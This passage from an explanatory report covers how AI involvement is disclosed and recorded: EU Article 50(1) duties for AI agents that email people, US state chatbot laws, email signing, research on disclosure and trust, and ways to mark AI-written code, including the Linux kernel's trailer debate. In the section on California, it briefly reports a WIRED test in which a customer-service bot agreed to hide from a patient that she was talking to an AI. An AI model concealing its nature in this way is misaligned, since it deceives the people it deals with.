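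More detail can also reduce trust, as Miotto and Helberger acknowledge. They cite *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 40 people read political and lifestyle news with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust, measured by questionnaire, fell only with the detailed disclosure, yet about two-thirds of the participants preferred it. With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since readers may have had good reason to be more careful. Still, a publisher that expects to lose readers by explaining how it used AI has an incentive to disclose as little as the law allows.

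The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) moved away from the compulsory categories. It proposed a simple common label first and, later, an interactive layer explaining what AI had changed, but noted that not all deployers would have the technology for that layer. In the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues set no compulsory categories but include an optional icon in three variants.

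The EU has published one icon for fully AI-generated content, another for content partly modified with AI, and a basic one that can be used whenever AI was involved. The fully generated icon applies only if there are no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting, according to PayTechLaw. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that people in user tests recognised the basic icon better when it came with a word such as "modified". ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, gives the wording of the two more specific labels as "AI + GENERATED" and "AI + MODIFIED".

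The notice with two rewritten sentences doesn't fit either of those. It isn't fully generated, because it contains human-written sentences, but it also didn't begin as a human text that AI modified. The shop can use the basic icon and add its own short explanation, such as "drafted by AI, edited by our staff".

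## Telling people that an agent is writing to them

When a customer writes to the shop about a broken mug, she may want to know whether a person will read her message. She can't tell from a label on the reply's text, because employees also send AI-written text. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act instead requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI system.

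The agent has to disclose that it is an AI whatever its message contains, even if it sends only the lawyer's returns policy. This duty began on 2 August 2026, without the transition period that applied to marking.

### The four conditions

In paragraph 30 of its Guidelines, the European Commission sets four conditions. A system falls under Article 50(1) only if it meets all of them:

1. It is an AI system, so rule-based quick answers don't count.
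2. The provider intends it to interact, which means that it can exchange information or actions with people in both directions. One question and one reply are enough, and the AI system may write first.
3. The interaction is direct, so the system itself communicates with the person.
4. The other party is a natural person, whether a consumer or someone at work.

The shop's 120-token email to a customer meets all four conditions. The agent composes it, sends it without involving an employee and can read the customer's reply. The email is too short for the Code's watermark, but Article 50(1) has no minimum length.

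Mail from a no-reply address may not meet the second condition, since the customer can't respond and so there is arguably no interaction. But one of the Commission's examples of a suitable notice is for "an email generated by an AI agent sent to a natural person", and it doesn't mention replies. The same agent may also answer if the customer writes to the shop's ordinary address. The provider would be safer labelling no-reply mail too.

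### What an agent has to disclose

Providers often can't tell in advance whom an agent will contact. An agent with a mail account may write to both a supplier's ordering software and the supplier's owner. In paragraph 31, the Commission therefore sets a default for uncertain cases. The provider must design and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an agent wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, including one who represents a company. If the shop's agent emails a supplier's general sales address, a clerk might well read the email, so the email needs the disclosure even if software ends up processing it.

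The agent has to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. A first line such as "An AI agent acting for Example Mugs sent you this message" would do both. Paragraph 36 gives an AI label at the top of an email as an example of a suitable notice. It also mentions credentials that let others verify an agent's identity, which matter more for keeping records. The people who instruct the agent are also entitled to disclosure, at each new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation and reporting.

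Paragraph 38 lists notices that are not enough on their own. For the shop's emails, these would include:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions
- a watermark or metadata that the customer can't perceive
- a signature such as "Your shopping assistant", since an assistant could be a person
- a general statement on the website that the shop's services use AI
- a technical remark such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models), which doesn't explain that the correspondent is artificial

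A single prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but people can join an email thread later, and under paragraph 143 each new person has a first interaction of their own. If the customer copies in her sister and the agent replies to both, the sister needs a notice too. The Commission considers reminders likely to be necessary in riskier contexts, such as complaints handling (paragraph 40). The agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is or seems likely to be confused. Putting the notice at the top of every message is the simplest way to meet most of these requirements.

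### Whether the Guidelines go further than the Act

The AI Act never uses the word "agent", as Conventus Law (2026) noted in an analysis of the draft Guidelines of May 2026. According to the analysis, the Commission considered introducing rules on agents through the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the Act, but decided against it. The Commission then used non-binding guidance, on this view, to change the default from disclosing where contact with a person is certain to disclosing where it is plausible. The final Guidelines narrowed the wording only slightly, from "likely" to "reasonably likely". *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), by the law firm William Fry, calls them a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50(1).

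The Commission's reason for the default is that a provider can't foresee every contact the agent will have once customers use it. The Commission wants agents to name the principal so that people know where an action came from, who delegated the authority for it and who is accountable for the consequences.

The default is easier to defend than the duty to name the principal. An agent is an AI system, and a company that sells one with a mail account must expect it to write to people, so the Act's phrase about systems "intended to interact directly" covers it without a special rule for agents. But Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A provider whose agent left out the shop's name might therefore persuade a court that it had complied, though few shops would want to send customers anonymous email.

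National regulators may well follow the Commission anyway. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, repeats the four conditions in its own guidance and addresses agents there.

### When an employee sends the draft

An employee rewrites two sentences of the 350-token draft and sends it. Under the third condition, someone who receives AI output from another person isn't interacting directly with the AI system. The Commission's example is a customer service representative who uses AI tools to help with her correspondence. The employee's email therefore needs no interaction disclosure, even though AI wrote most of it.

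This holds only if people have "properly reviewed and sent" the output and are the main interlocutors. The Commission adds that companies shouldn't use the mere possibility of human intervention or review to avoid the duty to disclose. Otherwise, a company could do so by giving a supervisor access to the agent's outbox.

Suppose the shop's software holds each of the agent's emails for ten minutes so that an employee can stop it. If nobody opens an email, it is the agent's own and needs the label. It probably needs the label even if an employee glances at it and doesn't stop it, because the customer's reply will go to the agent, which makes the agent the main interlocutor.

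Batch approval is harder to judge. An employee who approves 60 drafts with one click has sent them, but she can hardly have reviewed them properly. The Commission doesn't define proper review for correspondence. For published texts, it defines it as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone competent, which is a sensible guide but may be more than a routine delivery update requires. The two rewritten sentences in the shop's draft suggest that the employee read at least part of it, but not that she checked the refund amount.

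If an agent answers a customer at night and an employee takes over the thread in the morning, the Commission requires disclosure for the agent's messages but not for those the employee properly reviewed and sent. The employee would still do well to sign her messages clearly, since a customer who saw an AI label on the first reply may assume the agent wrote the rest too.

Mass mailings are less of a problem under Article 50(1) if a person reviews and sends them. emailexpert's *Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines with two weeks to run* (2026), an article for the email industry, advises companies to list every automated flow that converses with customers and check that each one discloses that it is automated at first contact.

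### The exception for obvious cases

A provider can leave out the disclosure if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI system. This standard comes from EU consumer law. In paragraph 44, the Commission has the provider first work out who is likely to deal with the system, including people outside its target audience, and then consider how much an average member of that group would notice.

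In the Commission's reading, the exception applies only where there is "almost no doubt left". The public's general awareness of chatbots and agents doesn't mean that people recognise one when it writes to them. A provider can't rely on the exception if the audience may include vulnerable people, such as children or people with cognitive disabilities, for whom it is less obvious that they are interacting with an AI.

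Anyone can be a customer of the shop, so the exception for obvious cases won't cover the 120-token email. It may cover the agent's exchanges with the shop's staff. The Commission's examples of obvious cases include an internal assistant for trained employees who know they are using AI, and a coding assistant available only to professional developers.

### What triggers disclosure in US states

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), the Act requires a company to disclose a chatbot if its presence is unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer does about a product. A customer who receives the correct refund would probably have acted the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote to her. State laws add more specific conditions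 that require disclosure.

California's 2018 bot law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, depends on intent. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability. DLA Piper observes that the required intent is so specific that it may often be hard to prove.

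Whether the bot law covers email is also doubtful. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website or application. A private message in a customer's inbox doesn't obviously meet that definition, though a prosecutor could argue that a webmail service is a public-facing application.

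A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have removed the intent requirement. It would have made every bot disclose that it was a bot before an interaction and answer truthfully when asked what it was, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). The committee described a test by *WIRED* of Bland AI's customer service bot. In a mock call for a dermatology office, the bot agreed to hide from the patient that she was talking to AI. The bill has been stuck in committee since August 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025).

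California then adopted a narrower rule. AB 1609, signed on 28 September 2026, requires companies to disclose whether a customer service representative is a chatbot, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). When a customer asks for a person, a large business must also try in good faith to provide one within 15 minutes or arrange a time to talk. Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) describes the disclosure duty as applying to large businesses from 2027, so a small shop is probably exempt. The 15-minute rule suggests that lawmakers mainly had phone calls and live chat in mind, and how the law treats email is less certain.

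The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a business that uses generative AI to deal with someone in an ordinary consumer transaction to disclose this if the person clearly and unambiguously asks whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. "Am I writing to a robot?" would count, but "Who is this?" might not. The agent therefore needs to recognise the question in an email and answer it truthfully.

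Utah has a stricter rule for people in regulated occupations, who need a state licence or certificate to practise. They must disclose AI without being asked in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data or financial advice. In written exchanges, they must do so before the interaction starts. An accountant whose agent emails clients about their investments could need to give this notice.

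Utah's definition of generative AI covers only systems that work "with limited or no human oversight", so a draft that an employee has properly reviewed falls outside it. A business is also safe from enforcement if its AI clearly discloses that it is AI at the start of the interaction and throughout. The label "AI assistant" is enough. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation.

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) applies to chatbots and "any other computer technology" used in trade with consumers. If a reasonable consumer might believe she is dealing with a human being, the business must clearly notify her that she isn't. This applies even if the business didn't mean to mislead her, and DLA Piper notes that a plaintiff needn't prove that anyone was misled. A business whose agent signs its emails "Emma, Customer Care" would almost certainly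 have to give the notice.

| Rule | The agent's email about a refund | The draft that an employee reviews and sends |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 50(1) | Disclose the AI and the shop | No disclosure |
| California bot law | No disclosure, unless the shop uses the email to deceive the customer into a sale | No disclosure |
| Utah, ordinary sales | Disclose if the customer clearly asks | No disclosure |
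| Utah, regulated occupations | Doesn't apply to the shop | Doesn't apply to the shop |
| Maine | Disclose if the customer might take the agent for a person | No disclosure |

Other states have mostly regulated a different kind of product. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that 11 states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers by June 2026. Many of the recent laws target companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or another lasting relationship. Washington's law, which starts on 1 January 2027, excludes systems used only for customer service, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

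Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* explains that many companion chatbot laws have similar exclusions, though their definitions vary. Washington, Connecticut and New York require a notice at the start of a conversation and a reminder every three hours while it continues. That schedule suits a chat window but would be awkward for correspondence in which a reply may take two days.

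A company that writes to customers in several states and the EU can put the EU label on every email. This is easier than following each rule separately, because the agent may not know where a customer lives, and it would normally satisfy the three state laws in the table as well.

### What email technology shows

A customer can't tell from an ordinary email's technical data whether a person wrote it. The basic email protocol doesn't check the sender's identity, so mail operators have added checks on the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner publish which servers may send its mail. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature. A third standard, DMARC, links these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

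With DKIM, the shop's mail server computes a short digest of the message body, combines it with selected headers, including the From line, and signs the result with a private key. It adds the signature and the name of the signing domain to the message. The recipient's server looks up the matching public key in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and checks the signature against the message. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the domain's key signed the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.

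DKIM doesn't show who or what composed the message. The shop's two emails probably leave through the same server and carry the same domain's signature, although an agent sent one and an employee sent the other. DKIM also doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign, so it can't prove that the message came from a particular employee's mailbox. A fraudster can register a domain, sign his mail with it and pass the check.

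A notice at the top of an email is part of the body, which a DKIM signature normally covers in full, so a valid signature shows that nobody added or deleted the notice after signing, but not that the notice was true. The shop could also give the agent its own subdomain and signing key. This would help an investigator separate the agent's mail from the staff's, though most customers would see only a slightly longer address.

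Email already has a header for automatic messages, Auto-Submitted, which an internet standard introduced in 2004. Its values distinguish messages that software generated on its own from automatic replies and from messages that a person sent. Its main purpose is to stop two automatic responders from answering each other forever, which two agents could also do.

But the header doesn't distinguish an AI agent from a template that inserts a name and a price, and mail programs don't normally display it. On its own, it would therefore fail the Commission's test for a notice under Article 50(1). The standard also discourages software from automatically answering messages that carry the header. If a customer's own agent used it to complain about a broken mug, the shop's agent would have to ignore the complaint or depart from the standard.

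### What disclosure does to trust

Companies have a reason to avoid the label, because people often trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested this in 13 experiments, which according to Verdict involved more than 5,000 people. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results:

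| Who disclosed AI use | Whose trust fell | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A professor who used it for grading | Students | 16% |
| A firm that used it in advertisements | Investors | 18% |
| A graphic designer | Clients | 20% |

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust in terms of legitimacy, meaning that people see the use of AI as a departure from how the work ought to be done. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded differently, when people already knew about the AI, and when disclosure was compulsory. They report in their abstract that, in a combined analysis of the experiments, the effect was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

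These experiments concern people and firms that used AI in their own work, so they are closer to the employee's email than to the agent's. Article 50(1) doesn't require the employee to disclose her use of AI, and the findings suggest that disclosing it anyway could make the recipient trust her somewhat less.

A field experiment on sales calls is more like the agent's email. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that didn't disclose their identity sold as much as proficient workers, but disclosing it before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%. That figure may not apply to email, because the chatbots of 2019 were far weaker than today's agents and a person who answers the phone can hang up at once. A customer waiting for a refund also has more reason to read on than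 someone who gets an unexpected sales call has to keep listening.

A short label at the top of an email may do less harm than a long explanation. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, the small news experiment described earlier, only the detailed disclosure lowered trust. But readers may judge a correspondent differently from a newspaper.

Silence carries a risk of its own. Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that trust falls even further if others expose the use of AI later, as the University of Arizona explains. Suppose disclosure costs a company *d* in lost trust, exposure costs *e*, and the probability of exposure is *p*. Staying silent is then cheaper on average whenever

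*p* × *e* < *d*.

If being found out harms a sender twice as much as disclosing the agent, the sender does better by staying silent as long as the probability of being found out is below one half. For a well-written email, that probability could be far lower, since neither the prose nor the DKIM signature reveals an agent.

Voluntary disclosure is therefore likely to be patchy, and companies that disclose may lose customers to those that don't. A legal duty probably won't remove the loss of trust, but it can spread the loss more evenly among competitors, and fines make it more expensive to be caught not disclosing. Utah's rule gives companies less reason to disclose, because they can stay silent until a customer thinks to ask.

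## Recording which code an agent wrote

The EU does not require source code to be marked as AI-generated, but many developers still want to know which lines an agent wrote. The most immediate reason is that people have to review the code, and an agent can write in minutes a change that takes a person hours to check. LLVM, a large compiler project, objects that unreviewed AI output takes more of its volunteers' time than it is worth. In a mailing-list discussion about the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, two developers wrote that disclosure helps them decide how to review a proposed change.

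Other reasons matter only after a project has accepted the code. Corbet (2026), a kernel developer, recalled that contributors had to name the AI model they used so that developers could later find its commits (saved sets of changes). Developers might need to check those commits if a court ruled against the model over copyright, or if the model tended to produce a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet didn't want to guess whether either use would ever matter. But if the shop's vendor announced that its agent had been writing faulty refund checks, the shop would rather search for the agent's commits than reread its whole program.

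Owners may also need records to defend their copyright, because US applicants must exclude AI-generated material from their claims. In a dispute over a recent file, the owner might well have to show which parts a person wrote. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) concludes from the same rule that without such records nobody could enforce the GPL, the licence that obliges distributors of modified Linux kernels to share their source code. That goes too far, because the kernel contains decades of human-written code that stays protected whatever happens to new patches.

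Linux kernel contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility. The line therefore identifies the person accountable for the code, who may have written none of it.

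### From commits to single lines

Git, the most widely used system for tracking versions of code, stores two names with each commit. The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever added it to the repository. If an employee runs an agent on her own computer, both fields normally contain her name, because git copies it from her settings. She can replace it with any name, including the agent's or a colleague's.

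A trailer is a line at the end of the commit message in a fixed format that software can search for. For the agent's 140 changed lines, the message could look like this:

```
Refuse refunds above the order total

The refund form accepted any amount. Check it against
the order before calling the payment service.

Assisted-by: LLM [codegen, tests]
Co-authored-by: Shop Agent <agent@mugs.example>
Signed-off-by: Dana Reyes <dana@mugs.example>
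```

Several coding agents have adopted "Co-authored-by", an older convention for crediting a second person. Using "Assisted-by" avoids calling the AI an author. The words in square brackets show reviewers that the AI wrote both the code and its tests. They follow a format that the kernel developer Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested in reply to a patch that Corbet circulated in July 2026.

On its own, the trailer proves only that someone, or some tool, put those words in the message. If Dana Reyes also signs the commit with a cryptographic key, others can check that the holder of her key vouched for the code and the message together, but not whether the AI wrote all 140 lines or four of them.

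A separate account for the agent gives somewhat better evidence. The hosting service records that the agent's account, not an employee's, uploaded the change and opened the pull request. The shop can also restrict that account, for instance by letting it propose changes but not merge them. The evidence depends on how well the shop controls access to the account, because an employee with its password or access token can upload her own work under the agent's name.

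None of these methods separates the agent's lines from a person's within one commit. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line, but Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes that it can't show whether a human, an AI or both made the change. *Agent Trace*, an open specification from the AI code editor company Cursor, defines a common format for recording this. According to Morph's *Agent Trace*, each record lists files, the conversations that changed them and the line ranges each conversation produced. Every range has a contributor type of human, AI, mixed or unknown.

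Suppose Reyes edited the last 12 of the 140 lines before committing them. A record with invented values could look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "id": "6f1c2b1e-0d55-4c8e-9a0b-3f6f0a7f2d11",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:30:00Z",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "4e7a90c2" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "refunds.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "urn:example:run-0412",
      "ranges": [
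        { "start_line": 20, "end_line": 147,
          "content_hash": "murmur3:51c07ab2",
          "contributor": { "type": "ai",
                           "model_id": "agentco/model-1" } },
        { "start_line": 148, "end_line": 159,
          "contributor": { "type": "mixed" } }
      ]
    }]
  }]
}
```

A reviewer can now concentrate on lines 20 to 147 and, if the shop has kept the conversation, read what Reyes asked for. The content hash, a short code computed from the text of the lines, helps software find them if someone moves them to another file.

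The record shows what the editing software recorded at the time. Without a signature, anyone who can edit the file can change "ai" to "human". The hash offers little protection because Murmur3 is a fast checksum that wasn't designed to resist forgery. Some tools add a signature. For example, agentdiff stores a signed record of the agent, the model and the exact lines with each commit. But a signature can't correct a wrong entry. If Reyes copied code from a chatbot in her browser, her editor might record it as human work.

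Line ranges also describe only lines that still exist. If the agent deleted a security check and put nothing in its place, the finished file has no line for the record to refer to. An investigator would have to compare the old and new versions in git.

### What a signed build adds

Customers and other companies usually receive a finished program without its repository. An attestation, a signed statement that others can check with the signer's public key, can link the program to the repository. Three open projects handle different parts of this work. In-toto defines a format for statements about software, such as "this build service made this package from that commit". SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build record should contain and how well the build service must protect it. Sigstore makes signing easier by tying a short-lived key to an existing login and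 recording the signature in a public log.

When the shop releases its new refund form, the build service fetches the commit, builds the package and computes its digest, a long code that changes if anyone alters a single byte of the package. The service then signs a statement containing the digest and the commit's identifier. Anyone who receives the package can recompute the digest and compare it with the one in the statement.

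The attestation proves which commit the package came from, provided the build service is trustworthy and secure, but not who wrote the commit. It also helps reveal whether a trailer has been removed, because git calculates a commit's identifier partly from its message. Deleting "Assisted-by" from that commit would change the identifier, which would then no longer match the attestation. In-toto also allows new types of statement, so a company could sign its line-level records in the same format.

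### How the records get lost

Developers often squash a series of commits, replacing them with a single new one. The new commit has its own message, so a trailer is kept only if someone, or the merging software, copies it across. The new commit also has a new identifier, so a line-level record that cites an old commit may refer to one that is no longer in the repository.

Later edits can gradually obscure which lines an agent wrote. If a colleague runs a program that re-indents the file, git's "blame" command will by default attribute every line the program changed to her commit, although she wrote none of them. If she copies 30 of the agent's lines into another file, the command normally attributes those lines to her too. A content hash can help identify exact copies, but renaming one variable changes the hash. After a year of such edits, "mixed" may be the only accurate label for most of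 the file, and that label doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote.

People also remove attribution on purpose. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a "Co-authored-by" trailer by default but lets users turn it off. When Corbet circulated his patch, he mentioned that at least one kernel maintainer was stripping "Assisted-by" trailers from patches before accepting them. The maintainer's repository then has no record of the contributor's disclosure.

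### Why code is hard to watermark

A watermark in the code itself would survive squashing, and the user couldn't switch it off. But a watermark depends on the model having a choice of tokens, and code often leaves only one that works. Python requires a colon to end the line `if amount > total`, for example, whereas in prose the model can often choose between "large" and "big".

The formula from the first section shows how much this costs. There, watermarked prose had 65% favoured tokens instead of 50%. Suppose that in code only a fraction *f* of the tokens is free to vary in this way, while the rest are favoured half the time by chance. For a text of *T* tokens, the detector's score becomes

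*z* = 0.3 × *f* × √*T*.

For 200 tokens of prose, *f* is 1 and *z* is about 4.2, as before. If only a fifth of the tokens in a 200-token function are free, *z* falls to about 0.85, which is indistinguishable from chance. The required length grows with the square of 1/*f*, so the function would need 5,000 tokens to reach 4.2 again. At ten tokens per line, the shop's 140 lines contain 1,400 tokens and score about 2.2. Roughly one unmarked file in 80 would score as high by chance.

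*Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by watermarking only the tokens for which the model had several plausible options, and the detector counts only those. In the shop's example, it would count 280 free tokens and ignore the other 1,120, which raises *z* to about 5.0. However, the detector has to run a language model over the code to estimate which tokens were free. Short functions also remain a problem, since 40 free tokens give a score of only 1.9.

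A model can assign similar probabilities to two operators when only one is correct, so using that choice to carry a watermark can break the program. *Marking Code Without Breaking It* (Kim, Park and Han, 2025) therefore leaves keywords, operators and other syntax out of the watermark. That leaves mainly names, text strings and comments, which are the easiest parts to rewrite. Programmers routinely rename variables and make other simple changes that preserve what a program does, without meaning to hide anything. Suresh and colleagues found in 2024 that such changes easily remove existing watermarks from Python code.

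### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Since neither records nor watermarks reliably reveal AI code, open-source projects depend on what contributors tell them. Their rules differ widely.

| Project | AI-written code | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Gentoo | Banned since April 2024 | Not applicable |
| QEMU | Banned in 2025; a proposal of May 2026 would allow some uses | Required under the proposal |
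| LLVM | Allowed if a person has read and reviewed it | Expected for substantial AI content |
| Fedora | Allowed | Required if a significant part comes unchanged from a tool |
| Linux kernel | Allowed if a person signs off | Expected when the patch is submitted, no longer by trailer |
| Debian | Allowed since August 2026 | Optional |

The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, cited copyright, quality and ethics as reasons for its ban, according to heise online's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*. QEMU, a project that emulates computers in software, gave a narrower, legal reason. In *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, Berrangé wrote that the licensing status of AI output was unsettled, so contributors couldn't credibly certify that they had the right to submit it. He thought it best to start with a strict rule and relax it later.

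In May 2026, Bonzini (2026) proposed relaxing QEMU's ban on AI-generated contributions because AI tools had improved since the ban. Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* reports that his patch would permit AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes. These are sensible places to start, since a small fix contains little original expression and a reviewer can check it quickly.

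The usual objection to a ban is that nobody can enforce it. Supporters of a ban in Debian, another Linux distribution, answered in Debian's *General Resolution* that it would be a statement of intent, which they trusted the community to follow in good faith. Debian's members instead voted to permit AI-assisted work, with disclosure optional and quality mandatory, according to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* (2026). Trust may be enough among people who have worked together for years, but a ban offers little protection against strangers, who are probably the main source of bad AI patches.

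LWN's *Fedora Council approves AI-assisted contributions policy* (2025) describes Fedora's rule, under which disclosure depends on whether the contributor changed the AI's output. The rule is easy to apply to a function pasted in whole, but less clear for the shop's change, where Reyes edited 12 lines and left 128 unchanged.

LLVM adopted its policy after a rise in LLM-assisted nuisance contributions during 2025. Under the policy, the contributor is always the author, must read everything before asking for a review and must be able to answer questions about it. The project wants labels to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM a machine generated. It also bans agents that act in its repositories without human approval, though it has made an exception for one bot that maintains build files. LLVM strongly recommends that people write their own pull-request descriptions, which also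 avoids the question of whether EU law requires a watermark in them.

### How Linux gave up its trailer

The Linux kernel's developers tried detailed disclosure and abandoned it within a year. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) dates their first rules to Linux 7.0. Those rules called for an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the agent and model version. Christian Brauner, a kernel developer, complained in July 2026 that this turned the project's history into free advertising for AI companies.

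Other developers questioned whether the trailer was useful. Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that he couldn't tell from the trailer how a contributor had used AI, or from its absence whether they had used it at all. Another participant argued that people obviously wouldn't disclose their AI use, because the rule penalised those who did. In a reply that month, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, said the trailer was already useful for many patches in his areas.

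On 22 July Corbet circulated Brauner's patch to shorten the trailer to "Assisted-by: LLM", and Hildenbrand and others approved it. The kernel's documentation then adopted the shorter form, which ended the advertising but also made it impossible to search for one model's commits.

By October Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind about keeping the trailer. At a summit in Prague on 8 October, the maintainers decided to drop the requirement, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the formal proposal's reasons: many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Laurent Pinchart objected that clear expectations are worth having even if some people disregard them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied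 that developers need to understand their code and that their choice of tools doesn't show how competent they are. The kernel's documentation no longer includes the section on the trailer.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks contributors to state which tools they used, which parts of the contribution those tools affected and, for code generated from a few prompts, the prompts themselves. The guidelines also cover commit messages that AI wrote or translated, but not spelling corrections or automatic renaming. Maintainers may ask for more tests, give the patch lower priority or reject it. Slashdot's headline overstates the change. Linuxiac reports that the proposal did not change these guidelines.

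An LWN report that LPAR quotes says the maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but now prefer to read it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Reviewers see that email when they need it, but Git doesn't store it with the code. Someone who later wants to find every AI-assisted commit, perhaps after a court ruling or a security scare, has to search old mail. The maintainers largely gave up the trailers that would have helped with that search, though so many were missing that the record was already too incomplete to rely on.

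### How much code AI writes

Counting trailers is the simplest way to measure AI use. Corbet counted 706 commits with the trailer in an early test version of Linux 7.2, or about 5%. For Linux 7.3, Linuxiac reports about 10% of 18,533 commits. If only half of the contributors who use AI disclose it, the true share for 7.3 would be about 20%, and if a quarter do, about 40%. Nobody knows what fraction disclose it, and Corbet asked the mailing list what the actual use might be. The count also doesn't measure how much code AI wrote, since a contributor could add the trailer after using AI for one function out of ten.

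Researchers who study agents across many projects rely on similar traces. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) built the AIDev dataset from about 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents, which they identified by signs such as account names, branch names and standard text that the agents add. They found that projects accepted the agents' pull requests less often than people's. AIDev is good evidence about agents that leave such signs, but it misses code that an agent writes and a developer commits under her own name.

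To find undisclosed use, researchers have to examine the code itself. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to do this for Python functions. To create the AI examples, they had one language model describe human-written functions and another write new code from the descriptions, so that the human and AI code did the same jobs. They then applied the classifier to more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. They estimated that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024. Today's share is surely much higher, because most current coding agents appeared after that.

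Given one AI function and one human function at random, the classifier rated the AI one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time. That is good enough for estimating a total, because researchers can correct for known errors. If a classifier catches a fraction *s* of AI functions, wrongly flags a fraction *e* of human ones and flags a fraction *q* overall, the true AI share is

(*q* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

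Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written functions, wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, and flags 30% of all functions. The corrected share of AI-written functions is (30 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 29%. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same, and they may change whenever a new model writes in a different style or people begin to imitate AI code.

The same classifier is much less useful for judging an individual contributor. In a project where AI writes 10% of the functions, it would correctly flag 90 of every 1,000 functions and wrongly flag 45 that people wrote. A maintainer who rejected every flagged function would be wrong about a third of them.

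## Attributing purchases, payments and contracts to an agent and its principal

When the shop's agent orders a 40-euro replacement, a classifier has almost nothing to examine. The order contains a product number, a quantity, a delivery address and payment details, the same data an employee would send when ordering by hand. A seller who knew that AI had produced the order still wouldn't know whether the shop had to pay.

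The question in contract law is instead whose act the order was, and in payment law it is whether the payer authorised the payment. Suppose the agent also mistakenly orders ten replacements instead of one, so the order costs 400 euros, twice the agent's limit. Nobody at the shop wanted ten, but the order looks ordinary to the seller.

### Electronic agents in US law

US lawmakers dealt with software that makes contracts long before today's AI agents existed. The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model state statute. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts without a person reviewing what it does, which covers both AI agents and simple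 scripts that reorder stock.

Section 14 allows such programs to make contracts. Under Ohio's version, which Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms* reproduces, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The shop therefore can't get out of either order just because no employee saw it.

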